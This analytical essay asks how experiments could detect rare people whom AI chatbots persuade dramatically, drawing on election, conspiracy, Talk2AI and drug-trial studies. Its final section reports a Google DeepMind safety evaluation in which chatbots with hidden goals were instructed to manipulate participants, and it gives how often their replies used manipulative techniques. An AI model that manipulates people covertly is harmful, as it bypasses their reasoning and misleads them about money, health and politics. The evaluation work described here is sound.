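Researchers can avoid the band by choosing cut-offs beforehand. Anyone with an effect above 50 points must either rise by more than 30 with the conversation or fall by more than 20 without it. If nobody among 2,000 treated people rises that much and nobody among 2,000 controls falls that much, researchers can apply the logic of the rule of three to each arm. They use 97.5% confidence for each limit so that both hold together with 95% confidence. Adding the two limits shows that at most 0.37% of people have effects above 50 points. With about 74,000 people in each arm and still no such changes,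 the limit would be 1 in 10,000.

This approach can work without identifying individual strong responders, but it needs very stable answers. If changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points and the average effect is 10 points, about 9% of treated people rise by more than 30 points and about 9% of controls fall by more than 20. The limit is then back at 18%, and recruiting more people does not lower it.

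## The voter dialogue experiments: averages, variances and causal forests

People answer more consistently about a US presidential election than about the policies in the UK experiments. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Their standard errors let us calculate how many people an experiment would need to detect a one-in-ten-thousand group of strong responders from an average, a variance or a count. The team also used causal forests to look for kinds of people whom the chatbots persuaded more than others.

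### Three elections and two opposing chatbots

In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. After three rounds of messages, everyone rated their preference again.

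The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and compared Mark Carney with Pierre Poilievre. The Polish one had 2,118 and compared Rafał Trzaskowski with Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, the researchers gave some chatbots the standard instructions and told others to avoid facts and evidence. The Polish experiment also had two further chatbot versions, one that could not personalise its arguments and one that received no advice on how to persuade.

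None of the three election experiments had a neutral conversation for comparison, so each effect is the gap between two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions. In Canada, the standard chatbots moved people about 4.6 points towards Carney or 5.2 points towards Poilievre, a gap of about 10 points.

| Experiment | People behind the estimate | Gap between the arms | Standard error | Implied standard deviation of the residuals |
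| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 0.44 | 10.5 points |
| Canada, standard instructions | 766 | 10.0 points | 1.29 | 17.8 points |
| Poland, standard instructions | 523 | 9.9 points | 1.66 | 19.0 points |

A residual is the part of a person's final rating that the starting rating and the assigned chatbot do not predict. The last column comes from the standard error of the gap, which is σ√(2/n) with n people in each arm, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The US experiment had about 1,153 people per arm and a standard error of 0.44 points, so σ is 0.44 / √(2/1,153), or about 10.5 points.

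The starting ratings and assigned conversations together explained 94% of the variation in the final US ratings, mostly because the sample was so polarised. Predicting that a committed Trump supporter will still give a rating near 100 accounts for a great deal of variation. The upper limit on the share of strong responders, from the discussion of sharp bounds, depends on the residuals rather than the percentage of variation explained. If the residuals are normally distributed, up to 2.5% of people in the US experiment could have an effect above 50 points, compared with 26% in the Canadian experiment and 29% in the Polish one.

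The experiments may also have missed some strong responders. About half of the US participants talked with a chatbot that argued for the candidate they already preferred, and many of them had almost no room to move further in that direction. Another 151 people answered the first questions but never finished. According to the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the platform saved only complete conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell when these people left.

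### Detecting the group from the average

Take the US value of σ and imagine a better experiment for this purpose, with a neutral control arm and plenty of room on the scale. Suppose that the chatbot moves 1 person in 10,000 by 60 points and has no effect on anybody else. The average then rises by 0.006 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% level, it has to equal 2.80 standard errors, as in the vaccine calculations. Solving for the number of people per arm gives

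n = 2σ² × 2.80² / (pδ)² = 2 × 10.5² × 7.84 / 0.006² ≈ 48 million,

where p is the share of strong responders and δ is the size of their effect. The two arms together would need more than a third of all adults in the United States.

Even this experiment could not be used to show that strong responders caused the result, because a chatbot that moved everybody by 0.006 points would produce the same average. In practice the chatbot also has an ordinary effect of several points, and nobody knows that effect precisely enough to detect an extra 0.006 points. An experiment the size of the real one would have an 80% chance of detecting strong responders only if they made up about 2% of participants and nobody else moved.

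### Detecting the group from the variance

A few very large effects spread people out, so the variance of the treated arm (the square of its standard deviation) should be higher than that of the control arm. The exact relationship is

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(effect) + 2 × Cov(Y(0), effect).

The last term is a covariance, which is zero if the size of the effect on a person is unrelated to the answer they would have given without treatment. If 1 person in 10,000 moves by 60 points and the rest don't move, the variance of the effects is approximately pδ² = 0.0001 × 3,600 = 0.36. The control variance is 10.5², or about 110, so that one person in 10,000 raises the treated variance by 0.33%.

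Comparing the variance of raw ratings can miss the large effects researchers are looking for. If the average rating is 50, someone the conversation moves from 20 to 80 is 30 points from the average with or without it, so this 60-point effect adds nothing to the difference in variance between the groups. Using residuals, meaning each person's rating minus the rating predicted from their starting answer, largely avoids this problem.

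How precisely an experiment measures a variance depends on the tails of the distribution. The standard error of an arm's variance is about σ²√((κ − 1)/n), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If r is the proportional increase in variance, the required number of people per arm is

n = 2(κ − 1) × 2.80² / r² = 2 × 2 × 7.84 / 0.0033² ≈ 3 million.

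This is a sixteenth of the number needed to detect the group from the average. The advantage comes from squaring the effects, which gives a 60-point effect 3,600 times the weight of a 1-point effect. But squaring also gives large errors more weight. If 1% of people make a 50-point error in either direction, and everyone else is slightly more accurate so that σ is still 10.5, the kurtosis rises to about 7 and the required number to about 9 million per arm.

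The variance could also rise without any strong responders. If everyone's effect differed slightly from the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, the variance would rise by the same 0.36. A chatbot is unlikely to move everyone equally to within half a point, so researchers would expect an even larger increase from this variation alone. A negative covariance between people's effects and the scores they would otherwise have had could also cancel the increase. This could happen if people who would otherwise have scored unusually high moved a little less than others, perhaps because they were near the end of the scale.

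Participants in both arms of the election experiments also talked to a persuasive chatbot. If some people respond strongly to any persuasive chatbot, the variance rises in both arms, and comparing the two variances would not reveal those responses. Lin and colleagues included neutral conversations in a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among strong opponents, the 50 who heard arguments for legalisation ended 14.8 points more supportive on average than the 49 who had a neutral conversation (standard error 4.4). With groups that small, the treated variance would have to be about 1.8 times the control variance for the difference in variance to be statistically significant, even if the residuals were normally distributed.

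### Detecting the group from a count

Researchers could also count the people whose final rating is at least 50 points above the predicted one. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, only about one person in a million would cross that threshold through error alone. About 83% of people with a 60-point effect would cross it, and the rest would miss it because error lowers their rating by more than 10 points. An experiment with roughly 100,000 people per arm would then be enough.

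The next table compares the three methods, first with bell-shaped errors and then with errors that have the same total spread but include a 50-point mistake by 1% of people.

| What researchers compare | What the group adds | People per arm, bell-shaped errors | People per arm, with 1% large mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.006 points | 48 million | 48 million |
| Variance | 0.33% | 3 million | 9 million |
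| Count of rises of 50 points or more | about 0.8 people in 10,000 | 100,000 | 5.5 million |

The count does best in both columns, but it is also the most sensitive to mistakes. About a quarter of a percent of people now cross the line by error, and a background rate that small multiplies the required sample by more than fifty. (The vaccine trials showed the same dependence on the background rate.)

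The figures in the last column are still optimistic because they leave out any ordinary effect of the chatbot. As in the conspiracy experiments, such an effect can cause people with large errors to be counted as large movers. If the chatbot raises everyone's rating by 3 points, this adds about six large movers per 10,000 treated people, seven times as many as the strong responders add.

### Sample sizes for differences between groups

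Researchers can also make the search easier by checking whether strong responders have something in common. The usual test is an interaction, which is the difference between a treatment's effects in two groups.

Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an average effect. If researchers split an experiment into two equal halves, each half has half as many people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times as large as the overall one. Subtracting one half's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, because both estimates have error. The difference between the halves therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect. To detect a difference as large as the average effect, researchers need four times as many people as they need to detect the average. If the difference is half as large, they need sixteen times as many.

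In the US election data, conversations about policy produced a gap of 3.8 points between the arms, and conversations about the candidates' personal qualities produced a gap of 1.9. The difference between these gaps was 1.9 points (p = 0.035), with a standard error of 0.88, twice the 0.44 for the overall effect. When the researchers excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check, the difference fell to 1.6 points and the p-value rose to 0.066, while the overall effect hardly changed. One referee argued in the peer review file that marginal findings like this would not survive a standard correction for the number of tests.

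For a group that makes up a share q of the sample, the standard error of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is

SE / √(q(1 − q)),

where SE is the standard error of the overall effect. For half the sample, this doubles the standard error. For 1% of the sample it multiplies it by ten.

### How a causal forest works

An interaction test requires researchers to name the groups in advance. If they try dozens of groups and report the largest difference, that difference may look convincing just by chance. A causal forest searches many traits automatically, with safeguards against this problem.

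The forest consists of causal trees, which Athey and Imbens introduced in 2016. *HTE I*, a tutorial chapter on heterogeneous treatment effects, describes how one tree works. The algorithm starts with all the participants in one group and tries many ways of dividing them in two, such as people under 40 and people over 40. For each division it compares the treatment effects in the two parts. A common rule gives each split the score

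(share in the first part) × (share in the second part) × (difference between the two effects)².

The algorithm keeps the split with the highest score and then divides each part again. A causal tree looks for splits that separate large treatment effects from small ones, even if the average outcome is the same in both parts, whereas an ordinary decision tree separates people with high outcomes from people with low ones.

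The highest score among hundreds of candidate splits is partly luck, so estimating effects from the same people used to choose the splits would exaggerate the differences between groups. The researchers therefore use one part of the sample to choose the splits and another to estimate the effect within each final group, which statisticians call honesty. The tutorial sets aside a third part to check the results.

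Its example uses a survey that asked people about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the wording assigned at random. The tree divided respondents into eight groups by traits such as age, income and political views. The effect of the wording differed by up to 23 percentage points between the groups. After a correction for multiple comparisons, five of the seven differences from the first group were statistically significant.

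A single tree is unstable because replacing a few participants can change the first split and everything below it. A forest grows hundreds or thousands of trees, each from a random part of the data. To estimate the effect for a 30-year-old woman who trusts AI, the forest compares treated and control outcomes, giving the most weight to participants who often end up in the same final group as she does. The result is an estimate of the conditional average treatment effect for people with traits like hers.

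The forest produces a range of estimates even when the treatment affects everybody equally, so researchers also have to test whether the variation is real. They can use the forest to predict effects for people it was not trained on, sort those people by predicted effect, and calculate the actual gap between arms at each level. The gap should increase with the predicted effect if the predictions reflect real differences, and stay about the same if they reflect noise.

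### What the forests found

For Canada, Lin and colleagues fitted a causal forest to the 766 people whose chatbots had the standard instructions, using 19 traits measured beforehand. Trust in AI ranked first in importance, a score based on how often the trees split on a trait and how early. People with more trust in AI moved further. For Poland, they combined the people whose chatbots had the standard instructions with those whose chatbots received no advice on persuasion, 1,061 people in total. Age ranked first in that forest, and older people moved less.

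In the peer review file, the researchers add that political involvement was associated with smaller effects across their experiments. They found no evidence that gender, education or race mattered. They added the causal forests after referees asked which groups were most susceptible, and labelled the results exploratory after a referee objected to treating them as confirmed.

The rankings may be less different than they appear. *HTE I* warns that a tree can split on a trait merely because it is correlated with another that matters. If younger people trust AI more, for example, the Canadian and Polish forests could have picked up the same pattern, one through age and the other through trust in AI.

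Costello and colleagues had more data for the forest they fitted to their four conspiracy experiments. The estimated gap in belief between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter, and a test for systematic variation gave a p-value below 0.001. The gap was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and smaller among frequent users of AI. Unlike in Poland, age was not reliably associated with the gap, and neither were political views.

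These figures combine movement in both directions. A gap of 39.1 points corresponds to an average of about 20 points each way, so even the most movable quarter had an average effect far below 50 points.

Part of the contrast between the quarters may come from the chatbots rather than the people. The forest's inputs included which study and model each person had been assigned to. The average movements in the two directions add up to about 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, about 25 for the ordinary GPT-4o, and about 16 for GPT-4o with the instruction to be accurate. This closely matches the range across the quarters, from 17.5 to 39.1. Differences between models could therefore explain much of the spread, but they cannot explain the result for trust, because Costello and colleagues measured trust relative to other people in the same study.

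The forest also used only conversations in which the model had tried to argue its assigned side. This removed most of the conversations in which GPT-5.2 was assigned to argue for the conspiracy theories but kept those in which it argued against them, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the people left in the two arms are alike.

### Why a forest would miss rare strong responders

Suppose that every strong responder belongs to a recognisable 1% of people, perhaps those who score very high on a measure of trust in AI. This would be an unusually good marker. If 1 person in 10,000 responds strongly overall, then 1 in 100 of the marked people does. If each of those responders shifts by 60 points, the marked group's average rises by only 0.6 points.

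About 23 of the 2,306 US participants would belong to this group. The standard error of the effect among them would be 0.44 / √0.01, or 4.4 points, seven times the increase the researchers would be looking for. Honest estimation, with the sample divided into three parts, would leave only seven or eight marked people to estimate the effect and raise the standard error to about 7.6 points. The whole sample also has a 79% chance of containing no strong responders.

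The forest would probably not choose the right split. Separating the marked 1% from everyone else has a true score of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6², or about 0.0036. Splitting the sample in half by an irrelevant trait would have the same score if the effects in the two halves differed by 0.12 points. Chance alone gives every split of the US data an average score of about 0.19 (the square of the overall standard error), more than fifty times the true score of the right split.

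More data would help, but researchers would need about 4,800 marked people in each arm to detect a rise of 0.6 points among them, or 480,000 participants per arm if they recruited from the general population. If they already knew the marker, they could recruit only marked people. Counting 50-point rises might then require just 1,000 people per arm, provided that large mistakes were extremely rare. Later vaccine researchers gained a similar advantage from knowing which days to examine. A forest applied to a few thousand people cannot identify the marker, so researchers would have to find it another way, such as through detailed interviews with people who had reacted dramatically to a chatbot.

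Even a clear rise in the marked group's average would not show that anyone had responded strongly, because the same 0.6-point rise could come from everyone in the group moving by 0.6 points.

### The case that persuasion affects people similarly

Some political scientists would regard this search as unpromising because they think people differ little in how they respond to persuasion. The best-known evidence is *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The average effects were small, and they were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and early and late in the campaign. This suggests that the small averages did not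 come from large, opposite effects in these groups cancelling out.

Coppock later extended the argument in his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, which draws on survey experiments on many policy issues. He argues that when supporters and opponents of a policy receive the same information, they tend to change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. This contradicts the theory that people who dislike a message often move away from it.

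Other studies of personalised AI messages are consistent with the small benefit of personalisation in the UK experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, forbidding personalisation reduced the gap between the arms by only 1.6 points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.9, so that experiment could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

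The question isn't settled. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that earlier studies disagree on whether groups respond differently to the same message, but says most scholars accept that targeted messages can work. In the conspiracy study's causal forest, effects also varied with trust in AI, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly uniform effect. It may matter that a campaign advertisement is short and the same for everyone, while a chatbot can spend several minutes responding to each person's objections.

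Even if Coppock, Hill and Vavreck are right about group averages, their evidence is of very little use for detecting strong responders as rare as 1 in 10,000. If every group contained such people at that rate, each group's average would rise by the same 0.006 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the effects would look uniform. Their 34,000 participants would include only three or four such people, spread over dozens of experiments.

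Comparing the variances of the treated and control arms could in principle test whether effects are uniform across individuals as well as groups, but it also needs large samples. Suppose individual effects had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, more than the average effect in the US election experiment, and were unrelated to people's other answers. An experiment as large as the US one, with a neutral control arm, would miss this variation more than half the time. Finding equal variances would be consistent with most people having similar effects, but it would not rule out a group of 1 in 1,000 who moved by 60 points, because that group would raise the variance by only about 3%.

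## The Talk2AI study: repeated conversations and retesting

If somebody moves 50 points after talking with a chatbot, an obvious check is to see whether it happens again in another conversation. In the Talk2AI study, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an AI model in spring 2025. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed the 3,080 conversations and concluded that some people are more susceptible to AI persuasion than others.

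### What Talk2AI measured

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. Each person kept the same model and topic for all four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics.

Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their views, and the conversation lasted ten rounds. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform added hidden instructions to participants' messages. The model had to point out fallacies in the person's first message, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. These instructions did not tell it to argue for any particular view.

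After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the model seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of giving it to a relevant charity.

The opinion-change score is each person's own estimate, with no rating from before the conversation to compare it with. It also doesn't show the direction of change, so a 60 could come from someone who now worries more about climate change or from someone who worries less. Carrillo and colleagues interpret it as a sense of having been influenced, more than as a measure of lasting belief change.

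They predicted this score with a random forest, which works like a causal forest but predicts outcomes instead of treatment effects. The forest accounted for 34% of the variation in the scores (R-squared = 0.34), but its typical error was still about 25 points. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, and people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of effortful thinking also tended to report more change.

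The 0.34 may be too high. The researchers repeatedly trained the forest on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, but the article doesn't mention keeping each person's four sessions together. If three of a person's sessions were in the training data, the forest could use their age, household size and personality scores to match the fourth session to their earlier answers. The researchers also chose the predictors that performed best in this kind of test, which tends to inflate the result.

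A mixed model, which gives each participant a personal baseline, provides more direct evidence of stable differences between participants. The measured predictors explained 17.4% of the variation in reported opinion change, and adding the baselines raised this to 55.4%. Lasting differences that the predictors missed account for about 38% of the variation. The remaining 45% or so is unexplained and changes from one session to the next.

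### Susceptible or merely changeable

Talk2AI had no control condition in which people discussed an unrelated topic with the same models for four weeks and then answered the same questions. The stable differences could mean that AI persuades some people more than others, but some people may report a change of opinion after any conversation, or after writing about a topic for 15 minutes. Others may tend to choose high numbers on sliders, and agreeable people might say out of politeness that a conversation influenced them.

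The study therefore measures how much change people report, which reflects their susceptibility to persuasion, how changeable they are in general, and how they tend to answer questions. The article title's claim that AI can persuade "only" susceptible people needs stronger evidence than this.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether the same traits predict persuasion elsewhere. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait, whereas in Talk2AI such people reported more change. Both results may be right, since someone who enjoys thinking may readily admit to having learned something and still resist a bad argument. The 2026 experiments also used a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion, but it predicted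 the outcome only weakly and inconsistently within individual experiments.

Talk2AI is far too small to detect rare strong responders. If one person in ten thousand is a strong responder, a sample of 770 people has a 7% chance of including any. Even in a huge sample, responders that rare with 60-point effects would contribute about 0.04% of the variation in scores as spread out as Talk2AI's, so a model could miss them completely and have almost the same R-squared.

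### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose we measure how far a person's belief moves in one conversation. We can write the change as

change = average + a + b + e,

where a is the person's lasting tendency to move more or less than others, b is an extra tendency on this particular topic, and e is everything specific to the occasion, including mood and rating errors. If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance.

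With one measurement per person, we see only the total variance. The next table shows three imaginary populations, each with a total variance of 400, so single-session changes have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Variance from lasting tendency | Variance from person and topic | Variance from the occasion | Correlation between two sessions on the same topic | Correlation between sessions on different topics |
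| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

One session per person gives the same spread in all three populations. A second session on the same topic shows how much of the variance is stable, and a session on a different topic shows how much of that stable variance holds for the person across topics. Talk2AI participants never changed topic or model, so the study does not show whether someone who reported large changes about vaccines would also have reported them about the climate, or with a different chatbot.

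Repeated sessions also help predict how far one person will move next time. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) describes estimates that combine a patient's own results with those of other patients. In the second population in the table, if the average change is 10 points and one person moves by 60, the best simple prediction for their next session on the same topic is 10 + 0.5 × 50, or 35 points. This method works well for most people, but it would underestimate a strong responder who moves by 60 points every time.

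### Senn's argument about drug trials

Medical researchers have argued about this problem for decades. In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines a trial in which 1,000 men try a drug for erectile dysfunction once and it works for 700 of them. The drug may work every time for 70% of men and never for the rest, or it may work 70% of the time for every man. Either would produce the same result, as would many possibilities in between.

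Giving each patient a drug and a comparison treatment only once each does not show which patients consistently do better on the drug. In another of Senn's examples, 24 of 32 asthma patients breathe better by a medically important amount on one drug than on another. This could happen because those 24 patients always do better on the first drug and the other 8 never do, or because every patient does better on it three-quarters of the time. Repeating the whole comparison with the same patients would distinguish these two extreme explanations.

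| Result of the two comparisons | Patients, if response is a fixed trait | Patients, if response is independent each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important difference both times | 24 | 18 |
| Important difference once | 0 | 12 |
| No important difference either time | 8 | 2 |

Each comparison alone still shows 24 apparent responders. Senn also calculates that if a drug improved every patient's breathing by 250 ml, ordinary variation could make 36% of them appear to fall short of a 200 ml target. He concludes that only repeated periods on each treatment can show whether patients consistently respond differently. His later talk, *Response quality and variation* (Senn, 2017), made the same point about a migraine trial that treated each patient once: "You cannot separate headaches and patients". Similarly, a persuasion experiment with one conversation per person can't separate differences between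 people from differences between topics and occasions.

In *Mastering variation* (2016), Senn concluded that the common belief in a strong personal element in drug response lacked sound statistical evidence. Later studies partly support him. In *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* (2019), Cortés, González and colleagues compared the variances of treated and control groups in 208 trials. A treatment that affected everyone equally would leave the two variances equal. They differed significantly in only 40 trials, though this is more than the ten or so expected by chance.

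On average, the treated variance was 0.89 times the control variance (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.97). If a few patients had responded dramatically and the rest hardly at all, one would expect the treated variance to be the larger of the two. Effects could still have varied between patients, because a drug that helps the sickest patients most brings everyone's results closer together. Cortés and colleagues suggest that some less ill patients may have had no benefit.

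A Swedish blood pressure trial used the repeated design that Senn recommends and did find consistent differences in how patients responded. Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs*, gave patients four drugs one at a time, in random order, and then repeated two of them. According to the protocol, *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, without the repeats a patient's better result on one drug might come from the season or normal daily variation. The trial had 280 patients. HCPLive's *Blood pressure treatment choice is not one size fits all study suggests* reports that the researchers estimated that choosing the best drug for each patient would lower systolic blood pressure by 4.4 mmHg more than giving everyone the same drug. The second round confirmed the first results in the same patients, according to AkdÄ,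 the German medical profession's drug commission.

So individuals do respond differently, and consistently, to some treatments. A few hundred people can be enough to demonstrate this when the differences are common, but detecting rare responses requires a different design.

### Retesting the people who moved most

Suppose researchers hold persuasive conversations with 30,000 people, and 1 in 10,000 is a strong responder who moves by 50 points every time. Another 1% appear to move that far in any given session because of errors or other chance variation. The researchers invite back only those who appeared to move that far.

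| Stage | People tested | Strong responders who move | Others who move by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First conversation | 30,000 | 3 | 300 |
| Second conversation | 303 | 3 | 3 |
| Third conversation | 6 | 3 | 0.03 |

After the third conversation, nearly everyone left is a strong responder. The two retests add only 309 conversations, about 1% of the number in the first stage. An experiment that counts large movers only once would need 15.6 million people per arm, as the vaccine calculations showed, because it cannot retest each large mover to remove false alarms.

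The design tolerates some missed responses. If strong responders cross the 50-point line only 80% of the time, about half of them will cross it three times in a row, and the researchers would still have almost an 80% chance of finding at least one who does. If ordinary persuasion combined with noise makes 7% of people cross the line, as in the first conspiracy experiment, the number of false alarms falls from 2,100 after one conversation to 147 after two, about 10 after three, and fewer than one after four.

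These calculations assume that false alarms are independent between sessions, which Talk2AI gives good reason to doubt. Suppose 2% of people have such unstable opinions, or pay so little attention, that they falsely appear to move by 50 points half the time, and nobody else produces false alarms. The first stage still produces 300 false alarms, but the second leaves 150 and the third leaves 75, compared with three strong responders.

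Neutral conversations solve this problem because people whose answers are unstable also appear to move after talking about a neutral topic, such as cats. The researchers could invite the 303 people from the first stage to ten further sessions, five persuasive and five neutral, in random order. Someone who moves at random half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of moving in all five persuasive sessions and none of the neutral ones. Among 300 such people, about 0.3 would be expected to show that pattern by chance. The ten sessions would require about 3,000 conversations, one-tenth as many as the first stage.

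### When a strong response doesn't repeat

A belief may not return to its starting point between sessions. *Response heterogeneity*, a review of personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, notes that repeated trials require each treatment to wear off completely, which is doubtful for psychological therapies. A woman who has gone from 30 to 90 cannot rise another 50 points on the same question. The experience may also have made her trust the chatbot more, or made her warier of it.

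Researchers could wait for her belief to drift back, have the chatbot argue the other side, or choose a new topic. Waiting won't help if the first conversation convinced her permanently, and in that case she may be the kind of person they are looking for. They should at least ask her the original question again a day later, without another conversation. If she had just slipped with the slider, her answer would probably return to about 30.

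A new topic leaves room for her opinion to shift, but it no longer tests whether she responds strongly on the original topic. If each of the three strong responders is susceptible on only one topic in ten, an average of 0.3 of them would pass a second stage that used a randomly chosen new topic. The researchers might then dismiss all three as false alarms.

Strong responses may also depend on when the conversation happens. Somebody who has just lost a job or a parent might briefly be unusually open to persuasion. In the extreme case, everybody would respond strongly in about one conversation in 10,000. The first stage would still include about three real 50-point changes, but almost nobody would repeat one. An empty final stage would therefore be evidence against stable strong responders, but it would provide little evidence about strong responses that happen once.

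Finally, many participants drop out. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, 814 (31%) completed all four weeks. If three strong responders each independently had a 31% chance of completing a study, the study would have a 33% chance of losing all three. Someone upset by the first conversation might be even less likely to return. The Talk2AI dataset also leaves out 1,367 full-length conversations because participants missed later stages or failed quality checks. Leaving them out makes weekly scores easier to compare, but researchers looking for strong responders should keep every first conversation and try to contact the people who left.

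### Two people in one arm have different conversations

Even a perfect retest would leave it unclear what the person is responding to. Everyone who reads a leaflet reads the same words, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the person writes. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. Although both are in the same arm, the therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll answers with an insult and the conversation becomes very rude.

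Fresh and Shin distinguish the effect of a conversation from the effect of a policy, the rules that determine how the chatbot replies to the conversation so far. With random assignment, researchers can estimate the average effect of one policy compared with another. They can't use it alone to estimate how a particular conversation would have affected someone else, because participants helped create the conversations, and the traits that shaped what they wrote may also have affected their final beliefs.

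A policy can also produce many different conversations with the same person, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Imagine a man who would move by 60 points in one out of ten possible conversations and not at all in the other nine. His average effect under the policy is 6 points, so by that measure he isn't a strong responder. Even if he has the conversation that moves him 60 points, he has only a 1% chance of moving in both of the next two, so he would almost certainly be discarded on a retest.

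For this reason, researchers have to specify what a strong responder responds to. If they mean someone whom a chatbot moves by 50 points on average, they need repeated conversations under a fixed policy. To identify someone whom it could move by 50 points at least once, they need to know how often that happens across many possible conversations, but a person can't have those conversations without remembering the earlier ones.

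Reading the transcripts of the people whose views changed most would not show what persuaded them. If most of those conversations contain detailed statistics, the statistics may have persuaded people, or people who were already coming to agree may have asked for more details. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly vary the chatbot's next message at a chosen point. But Fresh and Shin point out that almost every conversation is unique after a few exchanges, so there are few or no comparable people who received a different message.

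The policy also has to stay the same. If a chatbot remembers the first conversation, or its developer updates the model before the second, the retest uses a different treatment. A participant whose first 50-point change was real might then fail to repeat it because the treatment changed.

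## Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments: what a safety evaluation can claim

AI companies also run persuasion experiments to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants, most of whom talked with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026), which built the model, calls such evaluations the foundation of its tests for harmful manipulation. A smaller version of the studies had already contributed to the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

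### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They recruited paid online workers in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762), and studied public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants rated their support for a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but had more side effects. They gave each answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

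About a third of participants talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked with a chatbot that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.

Everyone then answered again and made two decisions. The first was a commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second involved money, and participants could donate part of a bonus, invest it or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.)

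In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the chatbot with manipulative instructions, the second for the chatbot without them and the third for the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed sides | 49%, 46%, 31% | 65%, 62%, 35% | 55%, 41%, 46% |
| Strengthened their view | 56%, 55%, 47% | 49%, 42%, 17% | 59%, 50%, 58% |
| Made the commitment | 40%, 39%, 34% | 20%, 19%, 17% | 21%, 21%, 20% |
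| Gave up or risked money | 15%, 15%, 12% | 62%, 60%, 52% | 11%, 10%, 10% |

The first row covers only people who initially disagreed with the chatbot or cards, and the second covers only those who were initially neutral or agreed. The chatbots had their largest advantage in finance. In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

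Instructions to manipulate changed what the chatbot wrote more than they changed its effect on participants. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique with the instructions and 8.8% without them, but the two chatbots had similar effects. Testing the model alone therefore can't show how many people respond strongly, even if researchers generate millions of conversations with simulated users and count very rare manipulative replies.

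### What these measures can register

A person changes sides by crossing 50 in the direction the chatbot or cards favour, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 49 does not. A person strengthens a view by covering at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, which takes only 5 points from a starting score of 90. People in this second category all start at or beyond the midpoint, so they cannot move more than 50 points. Anyone who moves further has changed sides and counts the same as someone who barely crosses the midpoint.

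The control group's cards also argued for one side, so the comparison shows only how much more persuasive the chatbot was than the cards. Someone who would move 60 points in response to either one adds nothing to the difference between the arms.

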